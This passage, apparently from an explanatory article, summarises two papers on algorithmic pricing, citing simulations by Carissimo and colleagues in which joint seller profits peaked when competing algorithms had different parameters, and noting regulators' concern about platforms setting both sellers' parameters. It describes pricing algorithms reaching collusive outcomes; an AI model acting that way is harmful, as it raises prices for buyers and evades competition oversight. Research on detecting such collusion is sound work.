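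Both papers conclude that regulators should look at how firms choose their algorithms. In the simulations by Carissimo and colleagues, joint profits were highest only when the two sellers' algorithms had different parameters. Whether sellers use the same parameters is therefore not a reliable test of whether they are colluding or acting independently. Carissimo and colleagues are particularly concerned about online platforms that supply pricing algorithms to competing sellers, because such a platform could choose both sellers' parameters.
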